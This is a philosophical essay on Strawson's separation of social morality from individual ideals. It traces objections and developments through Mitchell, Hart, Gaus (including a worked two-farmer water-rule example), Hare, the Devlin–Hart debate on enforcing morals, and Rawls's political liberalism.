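Mitchell's main objection to Strawson, in the Gifford Lectures, was that the core is not enough. No society has treated sexual behaviour as of no concern to anyone else, understandably, given how strong and common the desire is. On Strawson's account, any morality must acknowledge people's interest in sex and in having children, in some form and to some degree. Mitchell asked which form and what degree. A society has to decide questions that the core does not settle, such as whether marriage is for life, whether a man may have two wives, and who must feed a child whose parents never married.

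Britain had long taken its answers from a Christian ideal of marriage as a lifelong partnership between one man and one woman. That ideal also shaped its law of property and parenthood. Mitchell made the same point about property. Every stable society needs some form of property but has to adopt a particular one, and each form encourages different virtues. Thrift, for example, is more useful where people must save for their old age than where the whole clan shares whatever anyone brings home.

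Even the requirements in the core need more detail. Honesty is one, but in some countries most people do not consider it dishonest to hide part of their income from the tax office. Mitchell also observed that small farming communities tend to put politeness above accuracy, so a villager may tell a stranger that the next village is close because the stranger would like it to be. Societies also rank the requirements differently. Aristocracies have put honour above the preservation of life, and modern societies accept some injuries for the sake of convenient transport.

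Mitchell then posed a dilemma for Strawson about how a society should choose its sexual morality. If it follows an ideal, as Britain did, it seems to do what Strawson opposed and make the requirements of an ideal coincide with those of common morality. If it instead compares sexual codes by how well they satisfy people, ideals can apparently be ranked rationally, and Strawson has to give up his claim that they express incompatible truths.

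This problem is not quite inescapable. Strawson objected to an ideal that tries to "engross" the common morality, or take it over completely. A society can borrow monogamy from Christianity without requiring humility and love of one's enemies. It can also compare rules without comparing whole ideals. If children go hungry when nobody has to support them, it can make fathers pay without deciding whether family life is better than life in a monastery.

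The objection still exposes a gap in Strawson's account. If children would go hungry without a rule, that is a reason to have one, but several rules could keep them fed, and people will choose among them partly by what they think a family is for. Strawson could accept this, since he suggested that our ordinary idea of morality might come from an interplay between ideals and social rules. But he did not explain how people with opposed ideals could come to share one rule without some of them imposing it on the others.

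### Survival or needs?

A moral minimum is attractive largely because it seems beyond dispute. Mitchell asked what it is based on, and argued that neither likely answer gives defenders of the minimum everything they want.

If the shared minimum rests on what a society needs to survive, it is secure only because it is so vague, and it condemns hardly anything. Ancient Sparta and the Hindu caste system lasted for centuries, so they must have met the conditions for survival. If the minimum rests instead on what human beings need, a critic can condemn a society for what it does to its members, however long it lasts. But people will dispute any definite list of needs, and their ideals will influence what they put on it.

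Strawson's argument fits the second description better, as Mitchell partly recognised, because it appeals to individuals' interests, such as safety from violence. A society can survive without protecting those interests for everyone.

How damaging this is depends on which needs are in question. Hardly anyone disputes that people need food or protection from violence. Disagreement arises over needs such as dignity. Mitchell discusses R. M. Hare's example of a young woman who earns her living by striptease. Hare said that nobody's interests suffer, since everyone involved gets what they want, though some people would call the work degrading. Mitchell objected that this follows only because Hare defined interests by wants. On that definition, nobody can argue that the work is bad for her *because* it degrades her. People who count dignity among human needs will disagree with Hare about her interests,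 and their idea of dignity comes from a picture of how human beings ought to live.

Mitchell exaggerated a little when he suggested that a minimum is safe from dispute only if it is very general. The rule "Don't let your own members starve" is fairly definite and fairly unlikely to be disputed. But the undisputed needs are too few to settle how a society should organise marriage or tax.

### Different rules for different groups

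One solution is to let groups within a society follow different rules, which Hart called "moral pluralism" in a 1967 essay. Catholics could treat marriage as indissoluble while their neighbours treated it as an agreement that either spouse may end. Mitchell thought that Strawson probably favoured such an arrangement, since Strawson recognised that many ideals can only be lived out in a community. If the groups found that they needed more values in common, they could negotiate.

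Mitchell accepted that a society might reasonably try this, but pointed out that the society would still have to decide to, because the core does not settle whether it should. There are good arguments for trying. People put up with necessary restrictions more easily when they are free in what matters most to them, and, as John Stuart Mill believed, a tolerant society can find out how different ways of living turn out.

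A shared minimum also has a drawback for people whose ideals have a social side. Mitchell argued that such ideals need some support from the surrounding society. Where divorce is easy and nobody minds it, couples find it harder to regard marriage as a promise for life. Those who want to keep the stricter ideal may have to cut themselves off from everyone else, and then they face more pressure to conform within their own group than they did before. Strawson had made a similar point about dreamers in the style of Coleridge and Tolstoy, who imagine closed communities built around a single ideal. He said that keeping these communities pure requires "severance from the world at large".

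Louisiana has tried a mild form of pluralism about marriage. Since 1997 it has offered couples a "covenant marriage", which is harder to leave than an ordinary one. This shows that one legal system can have two rules about divorce. But very few couples have chosen covenant marriage, and a spouse who moves to another state can usually get an ordinary divorce there, which is roughly what Mitchell would have predicted.

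Pluralism about property is much harder. Two neighbours can have different kinds of marriage, but my owning a field consists largely in limits on what my neighbour may do there. If one group believes that land belongs to whoever fences it and another that land belongs to everybody, they will disagree about who may use a fenced field, so they can't each live by their own system. Mitchell added that both sides in the argument over redistributive taxation appeal to justice, and that a bare requirement of reciprocity cannot decide between them. He also doubted that many liberals would extend pluralism to groups that practise child marriage or exploit women.

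Hart's proposal therefore helps mainly where members of different groups can leave each other alone. Where they can't, they need a common rule and a reason for people with different ideals to accept it.

### Rules that everyone prefers to no rule

Gaus gives the most developed explanation in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), which treats social morality as a system of rules with authority over everyone in a society. In a review of the same title, Lister (2011) notes that Gaus leaves visions of the good life and conceptions of virtue and vice out of social morality. This is close to Strawson's separation of moral demands from ideals.

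Gaus's 2013 reply to critics cites both of Strawson's main papers on the subject: the 1961 paper on social morality and "Freedom and Resentment", a later lecture on the reactive attitudes. His *Précis*, a short summary of the book, mentions only the lecture. Gaus drew a premise for his argument from the lecture, while the 1961 paper was an earlier treatment of his subject.

Gaus began from the fact that people make moral demands on one another. A neighbour who tells you that you must not do something claims authority over your conduct, and he will object if you ignore him. In the *Précis*, Gaus asks what could give the neighbour this authority over someone who is free and his equal. If you have no reason of your own to accept the rule, he seems merely to be ordering you about.

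Gaus's answer is public justification: a rule has authority only if everyone subject to it has sufficient reason, by their own standards, to accept it. To test a rule, he imagines how it would be judged by "Members of the Public", who are the actual people of a society with somewhat better reasoning. The political philosopher John Rawls had imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position or their idea of a good life. Gaus uses no veil, so a Catholic and an atheist each judge a rule of marriage by their own convictions.

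The procedure, as Lister describes it, goes roughly like this:

1. People propose rules on some matter. A proposal must be general, and people must be able to know and understand it. Support for it must not depend on knowing that one will be in a privileged position, and it must not threaten anyone's basic good, such as their bodily safety.
2. Each person compares the proposals in pairs, and also compares each with having no rule at all. Gaus calls the absence of a rule "blameless liberty", because people may then do as they like without having to answer for it.
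3. Any rule that somebody ranks below having no rule drops out.
4. If everybody prefers one of the remaining rules to another, the worse one drops out too.

Several rules will often remain. People disagree about which of them is best, but everyone has reason to prefer any of them to none.

Gaus relied on the fact that a rule becomes more useful as more people follow it. Chance may give one rule a small lead, others join in because they want to cooperate with those who already follow it, and eventually nearly everyone does. That rule then has authority, although it was no better than the alternatives beforehand. Gaus generally relied on this process rather than a vote, because people would also disagree about which voting method to use. A memorial essay, the PPE Society's *Jerry Gaus*, says that Kant and Rawls had to "join forces with Hume and Hayek", who both stressed that useful rules can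 develop without anyone designing them.

This is a good but limited reply to Mitchell. Gaus could agree that people draw on their ideals when they judge a rule of marriage or property, but each person can draw on their own without accepting anyone else's. A Catholic may support a rule because it protects a sacrament, and an atheist may support the same rule because it protects children.

### Two farmers and a stream

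The following example is this report's own, though Alf and Betty are names that Gaus uses for his imaginary people. They live among other farmers in a valley where the stream runs low every summer. Alf admires enterprise and Betty admires shared work. The farmers are considering three rules about water:

| Rule | Worth to Alf | Worth to Betty |
|---|---|---|
| X: whoever first put the water to use has first call on it | 3 | 2 |
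| Y: everyone who farms along the stream has a share | 2 | 3 |
| Z: whoever owns the spring decides | any value | −1 |
| No rule | 0 | 0 |

Most western American states give priority to the earliest user of a river, while the eastern states generally divide its use among those who own land beside it.

Rule Z drops out, however much Alf likes it, because Betty would rather have no rule. X and Y both remain because each is worth more than 0 to both farmers, and neither rule is better than the other for both. A fourth rule worth 1 to each farmer would drop out because both would prefer X or Y.

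Suppose that farmers gain only when they deal with someone who follows the same rule. If Betty follows Y and the man upstream follows X, they quarrel and gain nothing. Betty deals with the other farmers at random. A share p of them follow X and the rest, 1 − p, follow Y. On average, following X gives her 2p and following Y gives her 3(1 − p). She therefore does better with X when

2p > 3(1 − p), which means 5p > 3, or p > 0.6.

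Once more than 60% of the others follow X, Betty does better to follow it too, even though she still thinks Y is the better rule. At 70%, X gives her 1.4 and Y gives her 0.9. Alf does better with X when 3p > 2(1 − p), that is, when more than 40% of the others follow it. So above 60%, everyone who shares Alf's or Betty's values will follow X, and soon the whole valley will. If the share falls below 40%, the whole valley will follow Y instead.

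The result is less encouraging when p is between 40% and 60%. Suppose the valley is large, half the farmers are like Alf and half like Betty, and each begins with their favourite rule. Then p is 0.5 and nobody gains by switching. Each farmer gets 1.5 on average, although Betty would get 2 if everyone followed X, and Alf would get 2 if everyone followed Y. Everyone would therefore do better if they all followed the same rule, whichever it was, but the farmers will keep to their favourites unless something makes them change.

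That push could be almost anything. A few new families who are used to Y might arrive, or some rich farmers might pressure their tenants until 65% of the valley follows X. The pressure might well be wrong, but X would still pass Gaus's test because everyone would still prefer it to having no rule. In his 2013 reply, Gaus accepted this kind of result, agreeing with the philosopher Nenad Miscevic that "contingent history can be justificatory".

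A vote would end the stalemate much faster, and Lister asks why Gaus was so reluctant to use one. Gaus objected that no voting procedure is uniquely justified. But he also held that people can converge on a justified rule by a process that is not itself uniquely justified, so they could converge on majority voting in the same way and use it to choose between X and Y. Lister sees no compelling argument against this, and the stalled valley is a fairly strong argument for it. Gaus did leave some room for politics. In his summary, he says that only some sort of democratic order can justifiably spell out basic rights in law, and that the state can quickly move people away from an oppressive custom. But he worried that it can just as quickly move them to a rule some of them have no reason to accept.

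### What counts as acceptable?

The table gave everyone's values in advance. In real disputes, people disagree about which rules others could reasonably accept, and even about what it means to have no rule.

Suppose strict Catholics can't accept any rule that lets people remarry after divorce, and their neighbours can't accept any rule that forbids it. No rule about remarriage passes the test, so the matter falls under blameless liberty. But a society in which people remarry as they please and nobody may blame them is very close to what the neighbours wanted. The Catholics may keep to their own practice, but they lose the support from public opinion that Mitchell thought the ideal of lifelong marriage needs. Gaus's starting point of blameless liberty is therefore not neutral between the two sides. It causes less trouble over child support, since nearly everyone prefers some rule to none.

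Property is the most disputed case. Lister reports that Gaus used his theory to defend extensive private property and to rule out socialism. Gaus argued, for example, that Rawls's version of market socialism would let people own consumer goods but not their homes. Lister shows that this misreads Rawls, who explicitly included dwellings and private grounds among the things people could own. Gaus also argued that officially socialist countries have had poor records on civil rights. Lister replies that this counts against one-party states, which Rawls and other liberal socialists rejected, and that Sweden and Denmark drew heavily on socialist ideas and stayed free.

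Lister seems to be right about this. Either way, two careful philosophers used the same test and disagreed about whether a family of economic systems passes it. Their disagreement is much the same argument about property that Mitchell said a shared minimum could not settle.

Something similar happens with aid to the poor. People who think only about what they need in order to act at all will want a fairly strong right to resources. But as Lister explains, Gaus thought they would not all accept this right once they considered their other values, because some believe that only the deserving should get help. They might still all accept weak duties of assistance. The theory thus ends up near the vague obligation of mutual aid in Strawson's core, which was supposed to need more detail.

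Gaus gave an example from parenthood in reply to the philosopher Elvio Baccarini. Some religious parents refuse medical treatment for a child, and the child dies. Alf believes that if the parents had reasoned well, they would have seen that this was wrong. Betty, who is religious herself, believes that they could have reasoned well and still refused. Gaus said that his theory determines what Alf and Betty should argue about but doesn't end the argument. That is probably unavoidable, but it means that people who hope to settle the rules of parenthood without arguing about religion will still have to argue about what religious people can reasonably accept.

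### Must everyone be able to accept the rules?

All of this assumes that a rule needs everyone's acceptance to have authority, which many philosophers would deny. They would say that if refusing the treatment is wrong, it is wrong whether or not the parents can accept that.

Gaus says that a moral rule must be one that people actually follow and can all endorse. Enoch (2013) attacked Gaus's theory at length in *The disorder of public reason*, and Giulia Bistagnino drew on his work for an objection that Gaus quotes. If endorsement makes a rule moral, she argues, it shouldn't matter whether people follow it, but if following it is what counts, it is hard to see why the rule is moral at all.

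The valley example suggests that people need a rule that they can endorse and that others actually follow. Betty can endorse both X and Y, so she can't tell from endorsement alone whether to wait her turn for the water or take a share. She knows to follow X because everyone else does. But common practice alone isn't enough, since the valley might have fallen into following Z. Gaus replied along these lines, comparing a good rule that nobody follows to a blueprint, which may be excellent but does not do the work of the thing it describes.

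Gaus also said that every society must build certain blueprints, which he called human rights, into its rules in some form. He calls a society that fails to do so defective and even "unjust". His reply shows that Enoch thought this conceded the main point, presumably because it accepts a moral standard that holds whatever people's actual rules are. Gaus denied it, saying that people in every society can endorse these principles. But in a footnote he offered a weaker version, on which we sympathise so much with the free and equal people who do endorse human rights that we presume the others would too, if they thought about it seriously. On that version, the theory depends more on an ideal of freedom and equality than on what everybody accepts.

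Gaus argued that this ideal is already present in ordinary life. His argument comes from Strawson's lecture, which treats resentment as a response to ill will. According to Gaus, Alf can sensibly resent something Betty did only if she could have worked out for herself that she ought not to do it. If she is conscientious but can't see any reason for the rule, she has shown no ill will, so Alf has nothing to resent. People who want to go on holding each other responsible therefore need rules that everyone can see reason to accept.

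The obvious counterexamples are sincere fanatics. Taylor, in *Public Justification and the Reactive Attitudes*, considers a conscientious SS officer who would still approve of his actions after much careful thought. Surely his victims may resent him. Baccarini had already put a similar case to Gaus, about Joseph Goebbels. Gaus doubted that Goebbels had reasoned carefully, since Nazism was openly hostile to reason, and added that we expect more thought from a government minister than from a bus driver. But if someone truly could not have seen that mass murder was wrong, Gaus thought, we should lock him up but it would make no sense to resent him. Gaus's doubt about Goebbels is reasonable, but it would be strange if people had to settle how well Goebbels reasoned before they could resent him.

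Taylor's main objection, which doesn't depend on the Nazi example, is that we could keep resentment without keeping Gaus's condition for it. He grants for the sake of argument that Gaus has correctly described when people now think resentment appropriate, and that Strawson was right that we can't give up resentment without giving up human relationships. But we could adopt a different condition, which Taylor takes from the philosopher R. J. Wallace. On this view, I can properly resent you for breaking an obligation to which I hold you if you can understand moral reasons and reasons could have influenced what you did, even if you couldn't have seen the point of that particular rule. Someone pushed over by the wind would still be excused, but the SS officer wouldn't. People who adopted this condition would go on having friends and quarrels much as before.

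This objection seems to succeed. Strawson argued that people can't stop caring about each other's good will. Caring about it doesn't commit them to any exact theory of when a wrongdoer has shown ill will.

Bláhová (2026), in *Reactive Attitudes, Moral Autonomy, and Rationalized Evil*, defends Gaus by giving the reactive attitudes a descriptive role in his theory. That may well avoid Taylor's objection, but then something other than resentment has to explain why a rule needs everyone's acceptance. In *Social morality and the primacy of individual perspectives* (2017), Gaus recast his earlier theory to put more weight on people's own moral outlooks, and he declined to rest it on deeper commitments. One can still support public justification as a decent way to treat people one disagrees with. But some people don't share that idea of decency and will see it as one more ideal, which is what Mitchell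 thought liberalism was.

### How much of Mitchell's objection survives?

Mitchell was right that the universal core can't settle the rules of sex, parenthood and property. Strawson didn't claim it could, and Gaus built a theory on the assumption that such general principles leave many rules undecided.

Mitchell was wrong, however, to conclude that Strawson's distinction is untenable. He thought that either ideals must be open to rational argument or the sphere of morality must admit controversy, and he accepted both. The distinction holds even if he was right about both, because a rule may owe its existence to an ideal and still be a fair demand on people who don't share it. Sunday became a day of rest for religious reasons, but an atheist who works in a shop may be glad of a day when her friends are free too, and she can complain if her employer takes it away. Similarly, Betty can object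 when somebody breaks rule X by taking water out of turn, although she has never admired enterprise.

Still, these rules don't favour all ideals equally. Rule X demands a sacrifice from Betty that it doesn't demand from Alf, and it may have prevailed only because more people like Alf moved to the valley. The sacrifice is greatest where people can't avoid living under the same rule. A couple who believe that marriage is for life can stay married in a country that allows divorce, but Betty can't take an equal share of the water in a valley where all the other farmers follow X.

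## Does the distinction support a liberal, tolerant society?

Betty has to follow a water rule that suits Alf's ideal better than her own, but nobody requires her to admire enterprise. She can still believe that a life of shared work is best and bring up her children to believe it too. If the valley also contains groups with different moral codes, it is what Strawson called a liberal society, one with "variant moral environments" where nobody tries to make their own ideal take over the common morality.

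Strawson said what he thought of such societies only in the last paragraph of the 1961 paper, and he was cautious about it. He did not think he had issued "any very definite invitation to moral or political commitment". He asked only what kind of society would suit somebody who sympathises with many conflicting ideals. His answer relies on things he had said earlier, and with those filled in it goes like this:

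1. Some people sympathise with many conflicting ideals of life and want to see many of them lived.
2. Many ideals need a group whose moral demands suit them, as an ideal of military honour needs something like a regiment.
3. So these people want a society that contains many such groups.
4. If one ideal dictated the common morality, people with other ideals would have to break the common rules or give up part of the life they admire.
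5. A liberal society contains the variety, and no ideal dictates its common morality.
6. So these people will be most at home in a liberal society.

Strawson concludes only that people of a certain temperament will be comfortable in a liberal society, not that such a society is more just than others or that anyone else should want one.

Even for people of that temperament, the argument gives a reason to live in a liberal society but only a weak reason to want all societies to be liberal. A lover of variety might find more of it in a world of very different countries, one devout, one military and one given to pleasure, than in a world of liberal societies that all look rather alike. The monks of Mount Athos in Greece, for example, govern their peninsula by a religious ideal and do not admit women. Someone who wants every sort of life to exist has some reason to welcome that, though a woman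 drawn to the life there might not. Strawson's phrase "at home" avoids the problem, because a person whose own ideal changes often would be miserable in any of the countries devoted to a single ideal.

### The defences Strawson declined

Strawson mentioned two familiar arguments for a liberal society and said that his lover of variety would use neither. One is that freedom gives the truth about life the best chance to prevail. In the Gifford Lectures, Mitchell calls this the classical case and attributes it to Milton, Kant and Mill, who assumed that there is such a truth and that people can find it. The lover of variety doesn't consistently believe this. The other is that freedom has the best chance of producing "a harmonious kingdom of ends", Kant's idea of a community of rational beings whose purposes all fit together, but the lover of variety doesn't expect people's purposes to fit together.

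The difference would show if people ever came to agree. In *On Liberty*, Mill expected the number of disputed questions to shrink as humanity improved. If a century of free discussion led everybody to see, correctly, that the contemplative life is best, the argument from truth would count this as a success. Strawson's person would think that something had been lost. (Mill might have had mixed feelings, since he also valued individuality for its own sake.)

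Mill's argument from truth assumes that truth tends to win in open debate. Strawson does not use this argument, so his case for a liberal society is unaffected if liars turn out to do better in debate than honest people. But Mill's argument could appeal to people who disagreed with him about how to live. A Calvinist who is sure that Calvinism is true, and that the truth wins in a fair contest, has a reason to want the contest. Strawson's argument gives her no reason to support a liberal society unless she also likes having non-Calvinists around.

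### Mobility and the single-ideal state

Strawson also thought that ideals and common demands separate most in societies with many kinds of overlapping groups that people can join and leave freely. In a fishing village with one chapel, "a good neighbour" and "a good Methodist" may describe the same person, and nobody needs to distinguish them. In a large city, a Methodist can't expect Hindu colleagues and a Catholic landlord to follow rules that make sense only to Methodists.

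This is plausible, but mobility can also reduce the variety that Strawson wanted. Mitchell complained in the Gifford Lectures that liberal humanism, his name for Strawson's position, weakens the claims that institutions make on their members. His example was the university, which he thought was under pressure from people who talked about "efficient use of the plant" and from people who saw a community as a temporary gathering of the like-minded. Similarly, an order of nuns would change in character if anybody could join for a month. Ideals that need a lifelong commitment from a whole group do less well in a mobile society than ideals that people can live by at weekends.

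A state can also try to make its whole moral climate reflect one ideal, such as religious devotion or military honour. Strawson said that because human ideals naturally differ, such a state will suffer "at least some stresses from which a liberal society is free". A state devoted to military honour will still have citizens with other ideals, and it must convert them, silence them or put up with them as failures. He did not say that such states collapse, or that liberal societies are calmer on the whole. Liberal societies have stresses of their own, such as the strain on religious parents whose children leave the faith.

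### Hare's liberal and Hare's fanatic

R. M. Hare's book *Freedom and Reason* (1963) also separates ideals from a morality based on people's interests, and Mitchell notes that Hare acknowledged the resemblance to Strawson. Hare defined interests in terms of wants, and used "ideal" to mean a picture of human excellence. His main example was St Francis, according to *John Hare’s God’s Command, 4.3.3, “Ideals”*, Moral Apologetics' summary of a book by Hare's son John.

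When people's interests conflict, Hare asked them to imagine their roles reversed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains the test with his example, in which A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors.

1. B is inclined to say, "I ought to put A in prison."
2. Hare held that "ought" applies to all relevantly similar cases. B is therefore committed to a general principle, such as that creditors ought to imprison debtors who won't pay otherwise.
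3. Hare also held that anyone who sincerely says that something ought to happen wants it to happen. B must therefore want C to put B in prison.
4. B doesn't want that, so B can't sincerely say that he ought to imprison A.

If B has no debts, he has to ask what he would want done to him if he were in A's position. He can escape the argument by giving up the word "ought" and simply imprisoning A, but then he isn't claiming that morality is on his side.

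Some people can keep using moral language and still escape Hare's argument. In Mitchell's retelling, a Nazi might sincerely say that if he turned out to be a Jew, he should be gassed too. Hare called such people fanatics, because they will sacrifice anybody's interests to an ideal, including their own. He thought that, luckily, there are very few of them. Hare's liberal also has ideals but lets other people's interests limit how he pursues them. In the chapter *Toleration and Fanaticism*, Hare (1963) has a liberal argue against a fascist to find out how far moral reasoning can go.

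The division between interests and ideals is less secure than Hare needed. Berki (1974) argued in *Interests and Moral Ideals* that it is untenable, and that one can distinguish liberals from fanatics only by what they believe. Hare's definition lends this some support. If an interest is whatever a person wants, a man who passionately wants a world without gamblers has an interest in getting rid of them, so it is unclear whether he is sacrificing interests to an ideal.

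From 1972 Hare tried to deal with the fanatic by treating ideals as preferences, to be weighed with everyone else's by their strength and the number of people who hold them. On this view, a fanatic gives his own preferences too much weight, which is a kind of egoism. But if enough people held strong enough ideals, their preferences could still outweigh those of a few victims, and Hare had to rely on such cases being unlikely. Moral Apologetics reports that he later admitted he couldn't fit ideals into his theory.

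Mitchell thought Hare and Strawson's disagreement over the word "moral", which Hare also applied to ideals, was only verbal. Their real disagreement, in his view, was over what justifies the morality of interests. Strawson based it on what people need to live together, and Hare on the logic of "ought" combined with what people happen to want.

Hare's liberal and Strawson's lover of variety also have different opponents. Suppose a painter abandons his children to poverty for the sake of art, and sincerely says his own father should have done the same. He is a fanatic in Hare's sense. Strawson would say he has failed in his obligations, but he isn't trying to make everyone else live for art, so he is no threat to a liberal society. Suppose instead that a temperance movement persuades a whole town, without threatening anybody, to regard drinking wine as a disgrace. Hare's liberal has little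 to object to if the townspeople are content, but Strawson's lover of variety objects because one ideal has become part of the common morality.

Strawson and Hare differ most deeply over sympathy. Strawson observed that some people can enter imaginatively into lives unlike their own, and he drew conclusions about those people. Hare's test, at least in its later form, requires everyone who makes moral judgments to weigh other people's wishes as if they were their own. If Hare was right, a liberal has an argument that applies to nearly everybody. But many philosophers doubted that merely using the word "ought" could commit a person to so much, and their doubt seems reasonable.

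### Devlin, Hart and the criminal law

In 1957 a British government committee under John Wolfenden recommended that private homosexual acts between consenting men be decriminalized. It said there must remain "a realm of private morality and immorality" that is not the law's business. Patrick Devlin, a judge, attacked that principle in *The Enforcement of Morals* (1959), a lecture to the British Academy, but said he would give no opinion on the recommendation itself.

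Devlin began with existing criminal law, under which a man who kills someone at the victim's request is guilty of murder, even if he is no danger to anyone else. If the law existed only to protect individuals, Devlin argued, the victim's consent would be a defence. He concluded that the law must also protect moral principles, in this case the sanctity of life.

Devlin argued that a society may use the law to defend its shared morality, as it defends its government, because it would fall apart without that morality. He called a society a "community of ideas" and held that "without shared ideas on politics, morals, and ethics no society can exist". He concluded that there can be no theoretical limit to laws against immorality, just as there is none to laws against treason. One man who gets drunk at home every night may hurt nobody else, but Devlin asked what would become of a society in which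 half the population did it.

Devlin proposed identifying a society's morality by asking what any twelve jurors would agree about after discussion. Their judgement might rest largely on feeling. He thought no society can do without "intolerance, indignation, and disgust", though a majority's mere dislike of something was not enough.

In practice he was more moderate than this sounds. He wanted as much individual freedom as the integrity of society allows, and thought lawmakers should respect privacy where possible and be slow to act on new moral questions, since indignation may fade within a generation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Limits of Law*, he didn't believe public feeling was strong enough to put private homosexual acts beyond toleration. But he also said that if a society genuinely found homosexuality so abominable that its mere presence was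 an offence, he did not see how anyone could deny that society the right to eradicate it.

Hart replied in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963), which *H. L. A. Hart on Legal Moralism and Social Morality* (Cuypers, 2024) discusses in detail. Hart started from Mill's principle that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others, but he loosened it. He suggested that consent is no defence to murder because the law may also protect people from themselves. He also explained why English law punished bigamy but not adultery. A public second wedding can outrage other people's religious feelings, he argued, so the law treats the bigamist as a nuisance rather than a sinner.

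Hart argued that Devlin's claim that society falls apart without its shared morality can mean two things. If it means that a society is its morality, then any change in the moral code ends one society and starts another, which is absurd. If it is a prediction, it needs evidence, and Devlin had very little. Devlin also seemed to assume that morality is a single web, so that a man who breaks a sexual rule in private weakens the rules against theft and murder. Hart saw no reason to believe this. He also pointed out that laws enforcing sexual morality made many people miserable, because sexual desire is much harder to suppress than the occasional wish to steal.

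Later history favours Hart on the prediction that society would disintegrate. Parliament legalised private homosexual acts between men over 21 in England and Wales in 1967, and the country did not disintegrate. A follower of Devlin could reply that the England of 1959 has disappeared, which is true in the same sense that the England of 1859 had disappeared by 1959, a change nobody had needed to prevent.

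Strawson's distinction can be used to question Devlin's move from shared rules to shared ideals. Devlin said that every society must decide whether a man may have more than one wife. He thought a non-Christian in England has to accept monogamy because it is part of the society he lives in, whatever he thinks of the theology. Strawson could agree with that. But Devlin also held that a society needs fundamental agreement about good and evil, and that people support monogamy because they consider it a good way of life. On Strawson's account, people who disagree about what life is for can still share a morality, just as the two neighbours both want the gas leak repaired. In 1967 Hart drew on the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who had distinguished societies held together by their members' similarity from those whose members do different work and need one another. Durkheim thought that modern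 societies are largely of the second kind, which supports Strawson's view.

Cuypers places Strawson on Hart's side and thinks Strawson would have wanted the law to enforce only a small part of morality. The evidence for this is thin, as Cuypers partly admits. Cuypers takes the few requirements that Strawson expected in almost any morality and treats them as everything Strawson thought a social morality contains. But Strawson expected a political society to have a common morality that contains much more, and he didn't say how much of it the law should enforce.

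Strawson also did not explain how to tell when an ideal has too much influence on the common morality. Devlin could say that the ban on homosexuality was part of England's morality because most people supported it. Strawson's condition of interest doesn't exclude the ban, because a homosexual man in 1959 still benefited from the system as a whole, for instance when the police arrested someone for burgling his house. Gaus's requirement that everyone under a rule should have reason to accept it would exclude the ban, but that is a stronger condition than any in Strawson's 1961 paper.

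Many philosophers and lawyers still think Devlin was partly right. When a journal marked the fiftieth anniversary of Hart's book in 2013, well over half of the contributors thought Devlin had the better argument, according to *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited*. Cuypers defends a limited conservatism. He supports laws against sex with corpses and animals, and believes that looking for a harm to justify them misses the point, because these acts are absolute taboos. But harm could also help justify these laws, since animals can suffer and the dead have families. An appeal to taboo must also distinguish these acts from homosexuality, which many people in 1959 regarded with the same horror.

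### Is the love of variety one more ideal?

While Hart and Devlin disagreed about what the law may do to people whose conduct others dislike, Mitchell's objection to Strawson was about what liberals say to people who believe they know how everyone should live. In the Gifford Lectures, Mitchell argued that the love of diversity is one more ideal, and concluded that Strawson's scheme can't satisfy serious believers, "for all its air of benevolent neutrality". Under the scheme, Christians and Marxists may keep their views as private preferences, with no authority over social life and no claim to objective truth, but they do not hold their views in that way. Mitchell added that a humanist who wants to base morality on science will also reject this arrangement.

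Suppose Ruth belongs to a strict church and believes that it teaches the only right way to live. She thinks the theatre corrupts people and puts their souls in danger. Her party may win the next election, and it would then close the theatres, as the English Parliament did in 1642. Someone who values variety tells her that closing them would make human life poorer. Ruth is not persuaded, because she doesn't think variety is a good reason to keep something so harmful.

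Mitchell's complaint covers three things. A society might justify its rules with an argument that Ruth must reject, such as the claim that there is no truth about life. It might have rules under which her way of life does worse than others, if only because her children can see what their friends are allowed to do. Or it might refuse to let her make her ideal compulsory. No society can avoid the last two for everybody, since any set of rules suits some people better than others, and Ruth's opponents would face the same problems if she won. The complaint about justification is more serious, because people who call their society neutral ought to be able to defend it without first assuming that Ruth is wrong.

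### Admitting the partiality

A liberal can agree with Mitchell, as Strawson nearly did. He wrote that the lover of variety is the "natural, though perhaps the sympathetic, enemy" of people who try to make the requirements of their ideal coincide with common morality, and someone who claimed to be neutral would not call himself their enemy. On this reply, liberals have an ideal of their own and, like Ruth, defend the society that suits it.

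This is less inconsistent than it may sound, because in a liberal society as Strawson defines it, *no* ideal takes over the common morality, and that has to include the ideal of variety. Such a society can require Ruth to leave the theatres open, but not to be glad that they exist.

But a liberal who admits this has nothing to say to Ruth that she has any reason to accept. If people like her become a majority, liberals can vote against them and resist them, but can't claim that they are making a mistake. The sympathy is also somewhat uncomfortable, because the lover of variety wants Ruth's church to exist and to go on believing that everyone should join it, but never to succeed. Ruth may prefer an opponent who thinks she is wrong to one who sympathizes with her in this way.

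Mitchell also argued that sympathy with other people's ideals can qualify a moral system only "adverbially", meaning that it affects how people apply their rules and not what the rules are. A sympathetic magistrate may be gentle with a man who has broken the marriage laws, but can't work out from sympathy what those laws should be. If so, even a society made up entirely of Strawson's lovers of variety would have to get most of its rules from somewhere else. Mitchell's point is correct but limited, since people who love variety can at least tell which proposals to resist.

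### Terms that many outlooks can accept

John Rawls looked for a justification of liberal society that would not depend on anyone's ideal of life. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he observed that people in free societies keep disagreeing about religion and the meaning of life, even when they are reasonable and well informed. The evidence is complicated, people weigh it differently, and their experience shapes their judgement. Rawls concluded that only state force could keep a society united behind a single view of life.

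Rawls therefore proposed principles of justice for a society's basic institutions only, built from the idea that citizens are free and equal and should cooperate on fair terms. Citizens with different views of life can each support these principles for their own reasons. For example, a Christian may support freedom of religion because they think God wants willing obedience, a follower of Kant because they value autonomy, and a follower of Mill because they expect good consequences. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. He also asked citizens to settle the most basic political questions by reasons that others could accept. He later said that they may give religious reasons as well, provided they add public ones in due course.

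One important advantage of Rawls's theory over Strawson's argument is that it doesn't assume there is no truth about life or require anyone to enjoy disagreement. Rawls regarded the liberalisms of Kant and Mill as views of life too controversial to serve as a public foundation, and he would have had to say the same about a love of variety. Ruth can accept his principles while believing that most of her fellow citizens are damned.

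But Ruth has to be what Rawls called reasonable. Reasonable citizens offer others fair terms and keep to them, and they accept that other people may disagree about the deepest questions without being stupid or wicked. If Ruth believes that God has made the truth plain and that people reject it out of sin, Rawls would say that the principles needn't be acceptable to her, and that if enough people thought as she does, society would have to contain them. So there is still partiality in the definition of "reasonable".

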